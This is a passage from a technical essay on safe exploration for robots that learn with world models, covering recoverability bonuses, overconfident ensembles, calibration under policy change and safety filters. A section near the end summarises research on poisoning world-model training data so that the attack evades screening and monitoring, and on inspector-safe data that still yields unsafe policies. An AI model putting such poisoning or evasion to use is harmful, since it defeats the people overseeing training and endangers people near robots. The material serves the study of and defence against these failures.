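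To calculate G, the agent takes the last state of an imagined explorer rollout and lets the main policy continue from there for five imagined steps. It compares D at each of the last three steps with δ, a running average of the main policy's usual score:

G = the highest value of σ((D − δ)/0.05).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.55. If the main policy gets back to a score of 0.58, G is about 0.65. If it gets no higher than 0.40, G is about 0.05. With a disagreement of 0.02, the explorer's bonus is 0.13 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the explorer learns to prefer places from which the main policy can return.

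RECON divides each 500-step episode into 15 parts and has the explorer act for ten consecutive steps at a random point in each, for a total of 150 steps. After deployment, only the main policy acts.

### Gains, losses and the role of recoverability

CMIL and RECON deploy policies with the same objective, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explorer's data. The table averages three training runs, under normal conditions and when the robot's actions took effect one or two steps late. Results are returns for the first two tasks and success rates in per cent for the others.

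| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL with delay | RECON with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 905.8 | 909.1 | 408.5 | 596.2 |
| Walker Run | 421.2 | 593.9 | 133.0 | 184.9 |
| Drawer Open | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Faucet Close | 30.0 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 85.0 |
| Handle Press | 75.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Hammer | 0 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| U-Maze | 40.0 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| PointMaze | 41.3 | 100 | 30.3 | 100 |

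RECON's gains over CMIL on PointMaze, Faucet Close and Walker Run are large. In PointMaze, CMIL tended to drift into the wall at a bend and had little data on how to recover, while RECON's explorer had visited the area around the path. On Handle Press, RECON did 5 points worse under normal conditions. The success rate on Hammer was 2.5 per cent, which is close to total failure, although Chen, Wang and colleagues call the gain there pronounced. With changed forces, masses or friction, RECON also did worse than CMIL on Hammer and Drawer Open.

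There were only three runs, and some of the results look noisy. RECON succeeded more often with delayed actions than without on both the faucet-closing and hammer tasks, even though delay should make them harder. Results across the eight tasks favour RECON overall, but the size of the gain on any one task is uncertain.

An ablation supports the idea of recoverability more directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues removed G, so that the explorer sought any uncertainty, and halved β to keep the bonus comparable. Early learning was about as good, but later performance was worse, most clearly on Walker Run and PointMaze. On a fixed set of the main policy's transitions, the explorer without G reduced uncertainty less efficiently than a policy that only imitated the expert, because it had used its steps on novelties that the main policy did not need.

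### Recovery is a prediction too

RECON predicts recoverability by simulating the main policy's return in the world model, and never tests it before the explorer acts. The explorer also seeks places where that model is uncertain. In PointMaze, predicted recoverability agreed well with whether the main policy actually returned to the expert's path, and looking further ahead improved the prediction. The agreement was weaker for a policy trained with CMIL, which suggests that the estimate depends on how well the surrounding region is already known.

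The estimate would fail badly at the open stairwell door. The model predicts a floor beyond the door, so the imagined robot turns round and drives back, and G might be 0.9. If the unfamiliar view causes a disagreement of 0.02, the bonus is 0.18. In a familiar corridor with a disagreement of 0.001, the bonus would be only 0.009. The explorer therefore learns to drive through the door, and RECON has no safety test to stop it.

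RECON can correct such errors when the robot survives them. The main policy takes over after every burst of exploration, so the dataset records whether it recovers. If the explorer leaves the robot facing a corner that the main policy cannot escape, that failure improves the next estimate of recovery. But a correction learned from a fall down the stairs comes too late to prevent the damage.

"Recoverable" also has a narrower meaning here than in research on safe exploration. A robot that bumps into someone and then returns to its route counts as recovered under RECON, because the discriminator scores only how closely the robot resembles the expert. RECON has no cost budget, and Chen, Wang and colleagues tested it only in simulation, where they began by gathering 5,000 steps with random actions.

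### Choosing between the two arrangements

The choice depends partly on what a real mistake costs. Suppose that cautious driving takes 200 hours to bring the delivery robot to a given level of skill and causes 0.01 accidents per hour. Bold driving takes 100 hours, roughly the saving COPlanner achieved in its better cases, and causes 0.2 accidents per hour. If an hour of driving costs $50 and an accident costs M, the totals are

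cautious: 10,000 + 2M
bold: 5,000 + 20M.

Bold driving is cheaper only if M is below about $278. That may be enough to repair a scuffed wall, but not a broken arm. The calculation also assumes that the cautious robot eventually reaches the same skill, which it won't if the data it needs can only come from actions its caution rules out.

Collecting more data cautiously is a weak substitute for collecting different data. In Atari experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, giving the passive agent a larger store of past experience mostly delayed its decline. Making the active agent behave more randomly did substantially more to improve the passive agent's performance relative to the active agent's. A cautious robot could likewise vary its speed and its distance from the wall within limits already known to be safe. This would have few drawbacks and give the model some data on small deviations.

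COPlanner's arrangement is the better choice when every failure ends in a reset and real steps are slow to collect, as with a slow simulator or an arm above a padded table. If good demonstrations exist and small deviations are harmless, RECON's explorer is likely to use its steps more efficiently than a general search for uncertainty. When a mistake can injure somebody or destroy the robot, only the cautious data-gathering policy is acceptable of the three, even though the imagination policy will learn more slowly and keep some of its errors.

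A designer can also vary the robot's caution by place and circumstances. The robot might explore boldly in an empty storeroom at night, deviate slightly from its usual routes when the corridors are quiet, and follow its backup policy near people. None of these settings supplies data on the stairwell. Those data have to come from outside normal operation, for example from a test rig with a net, and somebody has to realise in advance that the robot needs them.

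## When the agent misjudges its own uncertainty

Premise 3 allows the world model to be wrong in places, provided the agent knows where. A robot that knew it had no data on the stairwell would stay out of it, even if the route looked good in the world model. The safety tests in ActSafe and SOOPER depend on this ability.

Let M be the set of plausible models, and let C(m) be a policy's expected cost if model m were true. The agent calculates the highest C(m) in M and compares it with the budget. If the true dynamics f belong to M, then

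C(f) ≤ highest C(m) in M,

so a policy that passes the test really is within budget. If f lies outside M, nothing connects the two sides, and the pessimistic cost can be far too low.

When the model is a Gaussian process and the dynamics have a known limit on their complexity, As and colleagues prove that f stays inside M with high probability. They have no such proof for neural networks, and cite methods that adjust a network's error bounds after training. Wendl and colleagues cite the same methods, and found the spread of an ensemble reliable in their experiments. The calibration of these networks is still an assumption.

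### Five models that agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the delivery robot has driven down a linoleum corridor for months. Its five models predict that it needs 30, 31, 30, 29 and 30 centimetres to stop from its usual speed. One night the cleaners wax the floor. The waxed floor looks the same on camera, but the robot now needs 90 centimetres to stop.

The predictions average 30 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the agent sets its error bounds at three standard deviations, the plausible stopping distances run from 28.1 to 31.9 centimetres. The backup policy takes over when the longest of these equals the distance to an obstacle, so the robot starts to brake about 32 centimetres from a person standing in the corridor. If it slows at a steady rate, it is still moving at about 80 per cent of its original speed when it hits the person.

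The true distance is 95 standard deviations from the average. Bounds wide enough to include that distance would keep the robot 90 centimetres from everything on every floor, so the robot could hardly pass anyone in a corridor. Training another 50 models would not help, because they would all learn from the same data from the unwaxed floor.

SOOPER offers some protection here because its test adds up the real costs of the episode so far. A robot that kept scraping the walls would soon use up its budget and hand over to the backup policy. But the test helps only when harm comes in small amounts, and the first collision with a person may already be serious.

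### What ensemble disagreement measures

Ensembles can be badly overconfident even when the environment hasn't changed. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the world model of a four-legged robot released by the project that applied a MOPO-style penalty to long imagined rollouts. If the model's error bounds were calibrated, about 68 per cent of true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 16 per cent did after one step and 4.6 per cent after 100.

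One cause is that the five models share 89 per cent of their parameters and differ only in small final layers, so errors in the shared part do not show up as disagreement between them. The software also feeds the average prediction back to all five at every step, which keeps their rollouts from diverging. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. In Singh's own replications, all with separate rollouts, coverage was 42 per cent for ensembles with a shared part and 48 per cent for ensembles of fully independent models. Independence helped, but even the independent models had the same design and were trained on the same recordings.

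The disagreement still ranked errors well. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. That may be enough for an intrinsic reward, which only has to be higher in the more uncertain of two places. A safety test compares a predicted cost with a fixed budget, so the estimated size of the error must also be right. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect of this overconfidence on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

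Even ranking predictions by the models' disagreement can fail far from the data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors that work on the output of a pretrained image network. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, too close to zero to establish any relationship. A bold imagination policy is likely to try actions unlike those in the data, where the agent most needs a warning that its predictions may be wrong.

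In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem with Dreamer's type of world model. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks and compared 50-step imagined rollouts with what the same actions did in the simulator. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, even though the predicted body position kept moving away from the true one. The rollouts appeared to drift back towards states common in training. Those states also tended to bring high rewards, so the model overestimated the return.

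The delivery robot might, for example, imagine driving onto an unfamiliar glass walkway and, a few steps later, being in an ordinary corridor. If it checked only the last imagined state, it would find nothing unusual. It would have to record the highest uncertainty along the whole route, and even that would miss errors that cause no disagreement at any step.

### When the environment changes but looks the same

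*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested a situation close to the waxed floor, using a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on the output of a pretrained image network, changed the physics partway through a run, and compared each run with an identical one without the change. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became. "Surprise" is the difference between the model's prediction and its encoding of the image that arrived.

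| Change | Error in the block's position | Surprise | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between robot and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, first step | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the model's errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of these runs, compared with 5 per cent when nothing had changed. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent, more than any physical change did.

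This had two causes. First, the image network discarded some of the evidence. A classifier detected the change in friction from raw images with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.60 from the network's output. Second, the predictors made little use of the block's sliding on the slippery floor, although the network's output preserved it. When Khan and Šiljak removed all visible motion by replacing the two earlier frames in the input with copies of the current one, the prediction error changed by at most a few per cent.

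This happened because the training data contained only one level of friction, and the block moved only when the robot pushed it. The current image and action were therefore nearly enough to predict the next image, so training did not require the predictors to learn from the block's earlier motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not fix this, because none of its members would use the relevant information. They suggest using predictors that infer friction and similar properties from recent experience.

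The experiment covers one task and one type of model, and the three predictors had much less training than the published version. But the published version also ignored the block's motion, so short training does not explain that part of the result.

### Error bounds that fit only the cautious policy

Separating the two policies can spoil calibration even if the environment stays the same. Conformal prediction, a common way to set error bounds, measures the model's errors on data held back from training and chooses a bound that contains, say, 90 per cent of them. New errors will then fall within the bound about 90 per cent of the time if the new data come from the same source.

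Suppose the robot's bounds are right 95 per cent of the time on carpet and 40 per cent of the time on polished stone. The cautious data-gathering policy spends 5 per cent of its steps on stone, so the bounds hold for

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 92 per cent

of its steps. The imagination policy has learned a route that is 60 per cent stone. For that policy, the same bounds hold for

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 62 per cent.

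Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with a released world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. They used a sample that favoured small movements to set bounds meant to contain 90 per cent of errors. On a sample that favoured large movements, the bounds contained only 55 per cent.

They restored coverage to about 91 per cent by giving each calibration example a weight:

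weight = frequency under the new policy / frequency under the old policy.

In the robot's case, stone would get a weight of 12 and carpet a weight of about 0.42. A simple classifier can estimate the weights by learning to tell the two samples apart, and it doesn't need to know any outcomes. But a few examples then get most of the weight. In the arm experiment, 500 calibration examples were equivalent to only about 73 after weighting.

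The correction assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same effects, so it cannot account for a newly waxed floor. It also requires the old data to include everything the new policy does. If the cautious policy has never driven on stone, the weight is infinite and there is no data to reweight. Mittal and Gupta resampled existing recordings and predicted one step ahead, so their test was easier than running a new policy on a robot.

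The safety proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER need bounds that hold for every state and action at once, and even a successful correction doesn't provide them. Conformal coverage is an average, so all the misses could occur in dangerous states, such as at the top of a staircase.

### Dangers that the model has never seen

A cost model cannot be expected to predict a kind of accident that is missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two dangerous areas. When they made the model predict a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A safety filter that relied on these predictions would have allowed the drive.

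One remedy, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure in itself. It trains an ensemble alongside the world model and calibrates an uncertainty threshold on familiar data. It then trains a fallback policy in imagination to avoid both known failures and any step above the threshold. At run time, the fallback policy takes over if the next action would lead to a state from which it could not avoid both kinds of failure.

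In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives percentages from 1,000 starting positions per method.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successful runs | 71 | 28 | 1 | 13.5 |
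| UNISafe: known failures and uncertainty | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |

Adding uncertainty to known failures cut the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent, which is still far from safe. The third row is the closest to a purely cautious dataset. A model trained only on successes still gave some protection, but examples of failure made the filter considerably better.

How well the filter detects unsafe states depends heavily on its threshold. In a test with the simulated car, where the data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95 per cent of the unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues loosened the threshold by 0.3, it detected only 43 per cent.

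Seo and colleagues' calibration guarantees that false alarms on familiar data are rare. It does not limit how many dangers the filter misses, because the filter cannot be calibrated on examples missing from the data. They also acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong in a region that counts as familiar. The open stairwell door could be such a case, if the view beyond it resembles an ordinary corridor.

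### A backup policy that makes things worse

SOOPER's proof assumes that from every state, the backup policy incurs no more cost than the best policy would. The exploring policy can take the robot to states where this is false.

Suppose the exploring policy learns to use a loading ramp. The backup policy learned on level floors to brake hard, but hard braking on the ramp tips the robot over. The model has data on gentle driving there but none on hard braking, so it predicts an expected cost of 0.001 for a takeover when the true figure is 0.3. The robot passes the safety test and drives onto the ramp. When somebody steps in front of it, the backup policy takes over and brakes hard, and the robot tips over.

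There is little direct evidence on this kind of failure. The closest comes from a variant in the block-pulling experiment that learned its fallback policy by a conservative offline method, without a measure of uncertainty. It overrode about 55 per cent of the actions, yet the failure rate was 41 per cent, the same as with no filter, so frequent intervention does not guarantee safety. The result does not show whether the fallback actions were bad or came too late.

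A policy trained in imagination can also share the errors it should protect against. SPOWL's safe policy trains on sequences of states that the world model predicts, so a mistake about the ramp could mislead both the planner and the policy that replaces it. Latyshev and colleagues nonetheless describe the safe policy as unaffected by uncertainty in the model's predictions.

### Poisoned data and manipulated observations

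All the errors so far have been accidental, but someone with access to the training data can also introduce them on purpose. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, consider a developer who keeps updating a world model with recordings from robots in use. In simulated control tasks, altering a small fraction of the recordings greatly reduced the performance of agents that planned with the model. The model's prediction error on the altered recordings stayed close to normal, and the attack evaded the screening, robust training and monitoring methods tested.

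These experiments mostly gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim's model, and the defences were not designed for this attack. The attacks aimed to lower the agent's return, not to cause accidents. The experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not how likely they are to succeed against a well-guarded system.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) reports that recordings that look safe to an inspector can lead to an unsafe policy after passing through a world model. The paper demonstrates the whole chain for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but gives only a proof of concept for robot models that follow language instructions. A designer who separates the data-gathering policy from the imagination policy, and checks that the first caused no accidents, could therefore still end up with a dangerous imagination policy. The survey *Security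 of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) adds that a compromised world model can spread the problem if other systems use its generated scenes for training or safety tests.

There is much less evidence about attackers who alter what a robot observes while it is running. Hu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and do not test it. In the block-pushing results, disagreement depended more on how the scene looked than on how objects behaved, so a dangerous place that someone had made to look ordinary might raise no alarm. This is an inference from accidental changes, and an experiment with a deliberate attack could turn out differently.

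### When simulated actions have real effects

Premise 1, that imagined mistakes harm nobody, holds for an ordinary imagined rollout because no motor receives the policy's actions. But the same policy can also drive the robot, so safety depends on where the software sends those actions. If an engineer mistakenly connects an imagined rollout to the motors, the robot will take the kitchen corner at 1.5 metres per second in the real building.

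The boundary can also be incomplete. Suppose the designer has no good model of the goods lift and lets the practice program query the building's lift controller instead. Every imagined call then summons the real lift, perhaps thousands of times an hour.

An environment described as simulated may still be connected to real systems. Suppose an agent's instructions describe a building's door locks as simulated, but a configuration error has connected the test program to the real locks. An agent that relies on the description will treat unlocking a door as harmless, even though doing so will unlock a real door.

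A designer can make premise 1 much more secure by running all practice on a computer with no connection to the robot or any outside service, and then moving only the finished policy to the robot.

### Defences and what they assume

Recalibration widens or narrows a model's error bounds to match its errors on fresh data. For the four-legged robot, Singh found that the bounds had to be 6.6 times wider after one step and 42 times wider at the longest horizon, so a single correction factor could not work. A separate factor for each horizon fixed the one-standard-deviation bounds of the released model. The two-standard-deviation bounds should contain 95 per cent of the errors, but after 100 steps they contained only 84 per cent. Large errors, which matter most for safety, were therefore still more common than the bounds implied. The correction was also unreliable on recordings that a model had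 not trained on.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the size of the set of plausible next states and the threshold for calling a state unfamiliar. The guarantee from conformal prediction requires the calibration data and the data in use to be exchangeable, which roughly means they could have come from the same source in any order. This condition no longer holds if the policy becomes bolder or the floor is newly waxed.

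A novelty check before an action relies on dangerous situations looking unfamiliar to the model. A check after the action compares the prediction with what happened, and in the experiment by Khan and Šiljak this signal did respond to the slippery floor and the shove. The later check helps only if the first mistake is survivable. The delivery robot could make its first mistake safely by braking once in an empty stretch of each corridor every morning, though no similar trial is possible at the top of the stairs. On the waxed floor it would measure a stopping distance of 90 centimetres instead of 30, and it could slow down before meeting anyone.

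Hard limits can prevent that fall if they do not depend on the world model. Barrington proposes absolute prohibitions, and argues that they would also protect a system that has learned harmful behaviour from bad data. Barrington rounds very small expected harms down to zero so that ordinary activity remains possible. But if the agent supplies the estimate and its model wrongly predicts a floor beyond the door, the estimated risk of a fall is near zero and the prohibition never applies. A gate across the stairs does not depend on the model's predictions, and neither does a downward-facing sensor wired directly to the brakes. For either to help, the designer must have thought of the stairs, and the sensor must also work.

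Human approval relies on a person noticing what the model has missed, which depends on what that person can see. If the robot presents its shortcut as an imagined video, the video will show a floor beyond the door. Yin and colleagues found a similar bias towards success in models trained on demonstrations. A reviewer with the building's floor plan would do better if the plan is correct and the robot can wait for an answer.

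Staged deployment relaxes the limits on a new policy gradually, for example by running the robot at night with a supervisor before it drives among people. This relies on each stage resembling the next closely enough for success to carry over. By the rule of three, the robot also needs 300 trips without a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is below 1 per cent per trip. The count starts again whenever the policy changes, so a robot that makes 40 trips a day and retrains every night will never reach 300.
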